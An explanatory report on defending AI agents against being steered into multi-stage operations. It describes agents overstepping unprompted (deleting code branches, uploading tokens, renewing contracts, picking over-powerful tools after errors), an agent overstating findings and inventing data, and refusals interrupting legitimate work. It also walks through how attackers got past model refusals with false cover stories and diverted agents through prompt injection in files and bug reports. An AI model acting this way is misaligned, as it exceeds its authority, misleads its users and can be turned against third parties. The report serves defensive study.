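# Securing AI Agents That Can Be Steered into Multi-Stage Operations: What Developers Should Do

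## How an AI agent acts, and how it can be steered through many steps

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools over many steps. A chatbot built on the same model can only answer with text, while an agent can read files, run programs, send messages and pay bills. It may take dozens of these actions in a row before anyone checks the result. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices and handle customers' cases.

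The length of that sequence creates a security problem. Steering an agent means getting it to pursue an end that its developer or rightful user did not authorise. A steered agent can carry out a whole operation, such as an intrusion or data theft, as a chain, which is a sequence of actions whose combined effect matters more than any single action. For example, opening a configuration file and sending a web request are both routine in software work, but doing one after the other on behalf of the wrong person can amount to theft. A check that examines each action separately may allow both.

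### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies instructions and context, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes much the same cycle for the company's own coding agent, Claude Code.

A case from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies' security teams, shows the cycle at work. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets structured input. The code is kept in a private repository, where the agent can read files, run whichever tests the company has approved and submit a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that someone else must accept. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production.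 The work then goes round as follows:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the history so far and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run the parser's tests".
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs it.
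4. The harness appends the result to the prompt as text, and the model chooses again.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. For the parser bug, the agent might run the tests, read the failing file, edit it, run the tests again and report. In Anthropic's example, fixing failing tests takes three rounds of tool calls and a closing message, while a larger job can chain dozens of calls. Bolin says a single request could lead to hundreds. Anthropic's developer kit sets no default limit on rounds or spending, so developers who want a limit have to set one.

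Every action the model takes, such as changing a file or using a network, passes through the harness, where developers can stop it. Denying a call does not end the run, though. The model receives the rejection as text and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Credentials come into play at the third step, because a tool call runs with whatever access its environment provides. On a developer's laptop, that may include saved login tokens and an open network connection. The model can use a password without seeing it. OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived credentials for a single task and to keep longer-lived ones out of the model's context. It also warns that a harness alone does not isolate anything.

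Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server provides a list of tools with descriptions that go into the prompt, and it can change the list mid-conversation. In January 2026, according to Bolin, the Codex sandbox (an enforced boundary that limits what running code can reach) covered only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own guardrails. A developer who adds an MCP server therefore gives the agent new actions and adds new text to its prompt, and the sandbox may not cover those actions.

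The growing prompt also serves as the agent's working memory. When it nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Other memory lasts from one task to the next, and hostile text that the agent reads once and stores there can keep influencing its choices. OpenAI lists this "memory poisoning" among the failures that companies should test for, because the influence can spread to other users.

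An agent can also hand part of its job to a sub-agent, a second loop with its own prompt. Developers can give the sub-agent fewer tools: Anthropic suggests a document reviewer that can read and search but cannot edit. However, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the main agent's instruction takes the place of a user's request inside the sub-agent, so any task looks fully authorised there, even if the user never asked for it.

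### Three routes to an unauthorised operation

A user who wants to break into a network can claim a legitimate purpose, and the agent may have no evidence to the contrary. The attackers in the espionage campaign that came to light in 2025 did this. Better separation of instructions from data does not help here, because the lie is in the user's own instructions, which the agent is meant to follow.

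In prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code file. Suppose a file in the parser's repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code) and disable a security test. The agent opens the file for ordinary reasons, the harness appends its contents to the prompt, and the model chooses its next action from a prompt that now includes the hostile instructions. Developers routinely install packages and edit tests, but together these two changes would bring unvetted code into the product and remove a check that might have caught it.

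An agent can also overstep when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's internal log of such cases includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect. OpenAI describes a subtler case, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract was never part of its task.

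An agent that oversteps has not, strictly speaking, been steered by anyone, but it can do the same damage. Anthropic argues for the same defence in both cases, which is to block the action whatever prompted it. It applies this argument to misaligned models that pursue their own goals as well, though when it described the system it said it had not seen this in practice. The argument is persuasive for any safeguard that acts on what the agent does, but less so for a filter that screens incoming text for hostile instructions. Such a filter can help against prompt injection, but when the user lies or the agent is too eager, there is no hostile instruction to catch.

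### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate so that the database never treats it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (small units of text) and predicts the next one.

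Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. Codex marks each item as coming from the system, the developer, the user or the assistant, in decreasing order of priority, and developers train models to give higher-priority items more weight. But the labels are themselves input that the model has to interpret, and no mechanism forces it to follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured models' internal states and found that models infer the source of a passage largely from how it sounds, even when its label names a different source.

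Developers cannot simply train agents to ignore every instruction they find along the way, because following some of them is part of the job. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that tool documentation works by changing what the agent does. They also give the example of an agent asked to summarise a software issue, which discovers that the issue depends on another and sensibly summarises both. An injection differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from.

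Training can still make a model much harder to fool, but it cannot guarantee that every attack will fail. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely cured, and that designers should focus mainly on limiting what a fooled model can do.

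### Authority and reach

Least privilege, an older idea from computer security, bears on those limits. It is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, and Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent that must comment on issue 745 gets access only to that issue and its comment box. They add that the maker of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for, whereas an agent's task doesn't exist until the user types it. A follow-up request can change the task, so the right set of permissions has to change as well.

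A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, in which a compiler overwrote its owner's billing records because a user had named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, since it kept its own statistics in the same directory. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was to make the program present a specific authorisation for each file. An agent that uses its user's credentials to follow instructions in a hostile file makes the same mistake, but the confusion occurs inside the model, where Hardy's remedy can't fix it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

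How much this matters in a deployment depends on what the agent can do once it is confused. OpenAI offers three measures, illustrated here with the parser-bug agent.

| Measure | Definition | For the parser-bug agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Everything within the agent's reach: data, systems, possible actions and outside destinations | The repository and the tests, plus any other files, tokens and networks that its machine exposes |
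| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after all enforced limits | Wasted time or a harmful proposal, if enforced rules block unapproved packages, changes to security tests and unapproved destinations |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome before another independent decision is required | A draft pull request, if the agent cannot merge it |

The worst possible outcome depends mostly on the conditions in the last column. If the agent's machine can contact any address on the internet, private code could leave the company without anyone deciding that it should, which would be worse than an unwanted draft pull request. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits only the effect of sending it. The agent has still read the records, and the data could escape by other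 paths.

### How researchers score defences

The usual benchmark is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems with attackers' goals hidden in the data the agent reads, giving 629 security cases. Software checks the state of the simulated system to see what the agent did, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. The two measures need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% once a separate detector screened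 for injections. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed attacks with ones that adapt to the defence, and found many defences weaker than such figures suggest, with vaguely worded tasks especially vulnerable. AgentDojo also covers only one route to an unauthorised operation, since it assumes honest users and does not test whether an agent oversteps its authority unprompted.

### Five answers

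Developers have five main ways to respond. They can narrow the agent's permissions so that its credentials give access to little. They can isolate its code in a sandbox and add egress control, meaning rules on which outside destinations a program may contact. The July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tested this approach in practice. They can limit which actions the agent may combine, for instance by blocking an agent that has read sensitive data from sending anything externally. They can have a reviewer model judge each proposed action before it runs. Or they can require a person's approval for consequential actions, meaning those that are costly, external or hard to undo.

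Most specialists want several of these safeguards at once, but they disagree about which must hold when the others fail. Permissions, isolation and limits on combination work by fixed rules, so persuasive text cannot override them. However, someone has to write those rules in advance, and they sometimes block legitimate work. They are also poor at distinguishing a deletion the user wanted from one the user did not. A reviewer model can judge whether the user wanted a deletion, but like any model, it can be wrong. People can judge this too, but many start approving requests without reading them after handling many in a day.

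OpenAI holds that advisory checks, such as a reviewer model's verdict, should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Anthropic relies more on automated review, though it does not recommend it as a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Its auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a reviewer model, became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". David C warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and would rely first on safeguards that contain no language model.

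## Public cases of agents steered through whole operations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The main public source is Anthropic's November report on its own investigation, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

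### How GTG-1002 steered Claude Code

The attackers falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. A framework they had built around Claude Code and a set of MCP tools divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and assigned them to sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the framework kept track of how the tasks fitted together, so the sub-agents worked without the wider context. The cover story was plausible for almost any single task because honest security testers do many of the same things as intruders.

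Because the attackers ran the agent themselves, they controlled its permissions. The targets could protect their own systems but could not restrict the agent. Anthropic's remaining defences were the model's refusals and the company's monitoring of its accounts. The attackers got around the first with a false story. Monitoring detected the group's sustained activity, but only after the campaign was under way. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

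### What people still decided

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. The attackers had in effect kept human approval for consequential actions. They chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision about which data to take. Anthropic puts this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, the agent worked through a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal.

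Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because someone had to validate every result.

Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, so it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how hard that work was. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said the agent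 made thousands of requests per second. The agent made thousands of requests in all at the peak, often several per second.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Other security specialists criticised the report within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same objection and pointed to the low success rate. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators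 privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it.

These objections still apply to GTG-1002, because the later evidence concerns other attackers. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, now lists the campaign, but its entry appears to be based on Anthropic's account and so adds no independent confirmation.

Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques, reporting that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But this is limited comfort to defenders, because a familiar attack can still succeed, and an agent lets one person try it against many more targets.

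Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. This doubt has held up worst, because researchers outside Anthropic have since recovered attackers' own logs. One set, which became public in June 2026, records an unskilled attacker getting commercial agents to do almost everything he asked. In August 2026, the security group Cisco Talos described a larger collection in *Keep going bro, you've got this*. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), those logs came from hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed commercial models and easily got past their guardrails.

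Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That is still possible, but their choice seems less strange now that Anthropic has reported other espionage groups, one of them probably Russian, using Claude in much the same way.

### An unskilled attacker and 14 companies

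The June 2026 logs survived because the attacker carelessly ran his agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his entire working directory and passed it to the research group OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 agent sessions, which include the attacker's requests, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. Together with other files in the directory, the sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude Code did most of the work and Codex a little. This evidence is better than the evidence for GTG-1002 because it comes from complete logs and from researchers who do not work for the model's developer.

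Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) recounts that the attacker often gave only vague instructions and Claude filled in the gaps, from researching a target's exposed services to collecting its data. He knew little about protecting himself, and once asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name. In the GTG-1002 operation, people had to build an elaborate framework before the automation could start. This attacker breached 14 companies with ordinary coding agents, which suggests that lacking the skill to build such a framework was no longer much of a barrier.

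His cover story resembled GTG-1002's. He presented the work as an authorised "red team" exercise, in which a company hires people to attack it to find its weaknesses. Across all those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, and he worked around most of them. Most of the blocks came after he had stolen the data, when he asked what it was worth, which honest testers have little reason to ask. He eventually got a list of ways to make money from the data, although the logs contain no confirmation that he made any.

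The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least a generation behind the best available at the time. Newer models may refuse more often, but OALABS doubts that stricter refusals would solve the problem, since even people may be unable to tell an authorised test from a crime by looking at the work. The safeguards let most of the attacker's requests through, but they also interrupted legitimate work: OALABS's own researchers ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a log-analysis tool. Help Net Security adds that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to less restrictive models.

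The attacker used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a web developer. He compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole machine, including the agent, to a host he controlled. The developer's earlier sessions were still in the directory beside the attacker's. The attacker also had archives of other stolen Claude installations, so he probably did this routinely. This is a risk for anyone who runs a coding agent on a server, because a working installation can contain its owner's login, and whoever copies it may be able to act under the owner's name.

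### The same methods in many hands

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding such operations among every class of attacker it investigated. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cases it describes, a probably Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, and a Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates among its operators targeted about 50. Other cases involve several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. A single French-speaking activist broke into at least a third of 42 political and media targets. Free public software now provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

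Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, so they cannot show how common such operations are (a separate Anthropic study covers 832 banned accounts). The report is also one company's view of its own customers, but it is easier to check than the GTG-1002 report because it includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups. In the Russian case, Anthropic also notes that Microsoft had described the same method of theft and malware delivery two months earlier.

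In most of these operations, people picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit, while agents did much of the work in between. Anthropic cautions that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and deceptive emails, as attackers have for years, but at a speed and scale that would once have required a team.

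The speed matters most to developers who hold powerful credentials. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A company that reviews its security alerts each morning could easily have missed the whole intrusion. The harm an attacker can do then depends largely on what the token can open and whether anything stops its holder from using it to gain wider access.

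The damage can also spread beyond the company that loses the credential. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

Attackers also stole API keys, which let a program use a company's paid account with a model provider. In the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers took keys from their victims and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Attackers can sell a stolen key or use it to run models at the owner's expense. Their activity also looks like the owner's, which weakens the provider's monitoring because the malicious requests arrive mixed with a real customer's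 traffic.

The keys came from Anthropic's customers, who often leave them in public code, phone apps and websites by mistake, so none of this required a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys and agent integrations as carefully as the credentials for their live systems. A short-lived credential would have been of little use to an attacker over three weeks, and an owner who watched for unusual usage might have noticed the theft sooner.

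### Agents diverted by what they read

In all of these cases, the attacker instructed the agent directly. Other attackers have used prompt injection against legitimate companies' agents. A financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 got malicious instructions into an automated sandbox that a company in the AI industry used to evaluate AI. The attacker then obtained the credentials stored in the sandbox, including live API keys for several AI providers. A sandbox can isolate code from outside systems, but it doesn't protect secrets stored inside it.

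The attacker began using the stolen keys immediately, and a follow-on campaign used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. His stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to do so failed.

A case from February 2026 is better documented, because several parties have written about it. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort bug reports filed on its public code repository. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the agent could run commands and edit files, and that any user of GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, could trigger it by filing a report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a hostile report could take control of the agent. It had far more authority than it needed to read bug reports and perhaps label them.

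On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the release installed an unrelated but legitimate program on users' machines and contained no malicious code. It stayed available for about eight hours. Khan was not responsible. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the repository. His test shows that the attack was possible, but linking the flaw to the actual theft requires tracing the token. An incident record, *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*, traces the token to the bug-sorting workflow. According to the record, Cline had already removed that workflow but had not revoked its publishing credential.

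The outcome could have been much worse, because whoever held the token could have put harmful code into a tool that runs on developers' own machines, where the code might have stolen more credentials. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage from a hostile bug report. Once Cline knew about the flaw, it could have protected its users by revoking the token, even if someone had already stolen it.

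Two demonstrations in June 2026 suggest that many other agents are vulnerable to the same kind of diversion. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes controlled tests in which more than 100 coding agents acted on content that the researchers had planted in a service developers commonly use. Muncaster's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across the most popular agents. The planted code ran with the developer's full privileges, and agents followed the instructions even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Later that month, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme showed that the contents of a code repository could also divert an agent, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026).

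Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It found 2,388 organisations exposed to its technique, which is a count of possible targets rather than victims. Even so, its tests point to the same weakness as the Cline case: broad authority combined with text from outsiders.

The table compares the cases. For the stolen developer token and the stolen AI key, the last column is an inference from how each attack went.

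| Case | Route of steering | Authority the agent held | Safeguard absent or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Users falsely claimed to be testing defences and split the work into innocent-looking tasks | The attackers' own tools, then credentials stolen from targets | The model did not refuse; account monitoring caught the group only after the campaign had begun |
| Unskilled attacker and 14 companies, 2026 | User falsely claimed to be running an authorised test | A developer's stolen agent installation, then access gained at each victim | Most policy blocks came after the data theft; the stolen installation went on working |
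| Stolen developer token, 2026 | Criminals instructed the agent directly | One token, which led to full control of a cloud environment in about three hours | Narrow access for the token; fast detection and revocation |
| Stolen AI key, 2026 | Criminals instructed the agent directly | A victim's paid access to a model, for about three weeks | Early expiry or revocation of the key; checks for unusual use |
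| AI company's evaluation sandbox, 2026 | Prompt injection | Live API keys for several AI providers | Separation of live keys from untrusted input |
| Cline's bug-sorting agent, 2026 | Prompt injection through a public bug report | Running commands and editing files, in a workflow with a publishing credential | Narrow permissions absent; revocation of the credential late |
| Tenet's tests, June 2026 | Prompt injection through a developer service | The developer's full privileges | Limits on what the agent could run after reading outside content |

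## The case for narrow permissions

Even a thoroughly deceived agent can take only the actions its permissions allow. Specialists who put permissions first therefore want software outside the model to limit an agent's authority to what its current task requires. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, regardless of how it reasons or how well it evades detection. For example, Cline's bug-sorting agent could have done little for an attacker if it could only read and label reports.

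Most software has far more access than it needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These extra permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them. An agent is more likely to use them, since it chooses its own actions and may base that choice on text from an outsider.

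### Why the limits should sit outside the model

It would be simpler to give agents broad access and train them not to use more than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents can limit themselves in this way by giving 11 models 544 simulated tasks, such as changing an employee's manager in a company's records. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three were ordinary tools that worked through normal channels. The other three had more power than the task needed, for example by writing directly to the database without validation. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

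Six of the 11 agents used an over-powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks while they still had an ordinary one left to try. The rate ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Nobody was attacking these agents, and much of the overreach followed a failure. GPT-5.2 chose an over-powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but in 35 tasks it turned to one after two failures.

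Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Two Qwen models used an over-powerful tool in 70% and 88% of tasks with the errors, and in 8% and 6% without them. The errors in both studies were temporary faults, not refusals. But an agent whose harness has just blocked a call is also looking for another way to finish the task, which is a good reason not to give it access to broader tools.

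General safety training did not stop agents from using over-powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, which cut its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing agents to follow least privilege helped, but less so once tools had failed. Training aimed specifically at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of over-powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

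Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of over-powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, however, the agents tried all the ordinary tools once and then used an over-powerful one anyway. Combining the labels with a least-privilege instruction usually worked best. On the largest Qwen model, the combination raised the share of tasks completed without an over-powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on that measure with the instruction alone.

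Newer models may choose more carefully than the ones in these studies, but even a model that overreaches in 3% of tasks will do so regularly in a company that runs thousands of tasks. The agents in these studies also had no attacker prompting them to overreach. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels to supplement enforcement, and say the labels must come from a source the agent's input cannot change.

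### Five levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check authority at every tool call instead of trusting a broad credential the agent received at the start. Developers can narrow access at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether it may call a tool at a given step, which arguments it may use, how much data a call returns, and what a sub-agent inherits.

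The easiest way to narrow an agent's permissions is to hide the tools it does not need. An agent that summarises bug reports, for example, does not need a tool for deleting repositories. Many developers stop there because common agent frameworks do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of such frameworks, found that by default they control which tools are available to an agent but do not check whether a particular call is authorised.

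Checking each step also lets permissions depend on timing. The parser-bug agent may eventually need to submit a draft pull request, but it has no reason to do so before it has edited anything. A step-level rule can withhold that tool until the tests have run.

The arguments an agent passes to a tool often matter more than the choice of tool. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out that current web authorisation gives an agent a general power to make transfers, when the user's task may imply only a transfer of $100 to Bob. With that power, the agent can send any amount to anyone. They propose treating the user's request as authorisation for only the specific operations it implies.

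Limiting the data a tool returns protects against disclosure. An agent that drafts replies to customers may need the date of someone's last order but not their full payment history. If the tool returns only the date, a hostile instruction cannot make the agent leak the rest. Returning less text written by outsiders also leaves attackers fewer places to hide such an instruction.

The last level is delegation, where a sub-agent should receive no more authority than its part of the job requires, and never more than the main agent has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness that predicts what authority a task will need and sets that as a ceiling before the agent reads any text from the repository. To delegate work, the main agent must request a specific grant for the sub-agent within that ceiling. A hostile file might still influence how the agent divides its authority,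 but it cannot raise the ceiling.

### Credentials, brokers and identities

These limits depend on the credentials that enforce them. In OpenAI's recommended design, a user's request creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The harness exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and action. For the parser bug, it might obtain one credential to read the repository and later another to open a draft pull request. If the task needs more access, the agent pauses until someone decides whether to grant it. The credentials expire when the task ends.

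AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire automatically, extra access only when the agent needs it, and tighter boundaries when the agent handles sensitive data.

Developers need credentials that expire early and have narrow permissions. Early expiry would have cut short the three-week use of a stolen AI key, but it might not have prevented the three-hour takeover of a cloud environment, because the stolen token gave access to too much.

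Companies also need a way to cancel credentials before they expire. OpenAI warns that a token an agent has passed to another service may remain valid after the agent is stopped, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Responders have to stop the agent, revoke its credentials, and check that both steps worked.

A credential broker is a trusted service that keeps real passwords and keys away from the model. MiniScope, a research system from Berkeley and IBM, includes one. The agent receives only a session token and attaches it to each call. A checker outside the agent compares the call with the session's permissions and, if they allow it, forwards the call with the user's real credential. Because the model never has the real credential, a hostile instruction cannot make the model reveal it. In the AI company's evaluation sandbox, such a broker could have kept the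 live keys out of the place where untrusted input arrived.

An overly broad permission is still unsafe when requests go through a broker. If the permissions allow the agent to delete every file, the broker will forward a request to do so.

OpenAI also advises companies to give agents their own identities. When an agent logs in as the developer, the services it uses cannot distinguish between the two. They cannot give the agent less access than the developer has or block it without also blocking the developer, and their logs attribute its actions to the developer. A separate identity removes these problems if the records also link each action to the task and the person who requested it. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and limited roles may read or change sensitive data beyond what anyone intended.

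Surapani and colleagues want someone to be able to trace every consequential action to whoever authorised it, confirm that it stayed within what the authoriser delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

### MCP permissions and tools that change

MCP authorisation builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, named bundles of permissions such as "read calendar events". According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the current MCP specification recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. A server that checks a token must also treat a broad scope as including the narrower ones beneath it.

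Granting an agent the narrowest scope that is enough for its task is sensible, but it isn't always clear which scope that is. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could use 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions through more than one branch of Calendar's scope hierarchy. Some scopes with narrower-sounding names also unlocked more functions than scopes with broader-sounding names. Two scopes may both be enough for a task while each permits something the other does not. There is then no single minimum, and someone has to decide which excess permissions matter less.

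Even a well-chosen scope can become too broad when a tool changes. A company may approve a connector that can only read data, and a later update may let it write or send data too. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed them, because the original approval covered only what the tool could do at the time. It also recommends testing the new action together with the agent's other tools and keeping a way to switch a connector off in an emergency.

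A fresh review matters most when the agent already has more permissions than it needs. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues examined connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six configurations that requested more access than their functions required. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector only had functions for reading emails, but the permissions it requested also allowed it to change and delete them. If an update had added a delete function, Gmail would have allowed it without asking the user again. The companies may have changed these settings since.

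### Progent: rules for each task

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a user might make. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule.

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, permitting only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes a wider policy that permits reading emails and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy so that messages can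 go only to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the software blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

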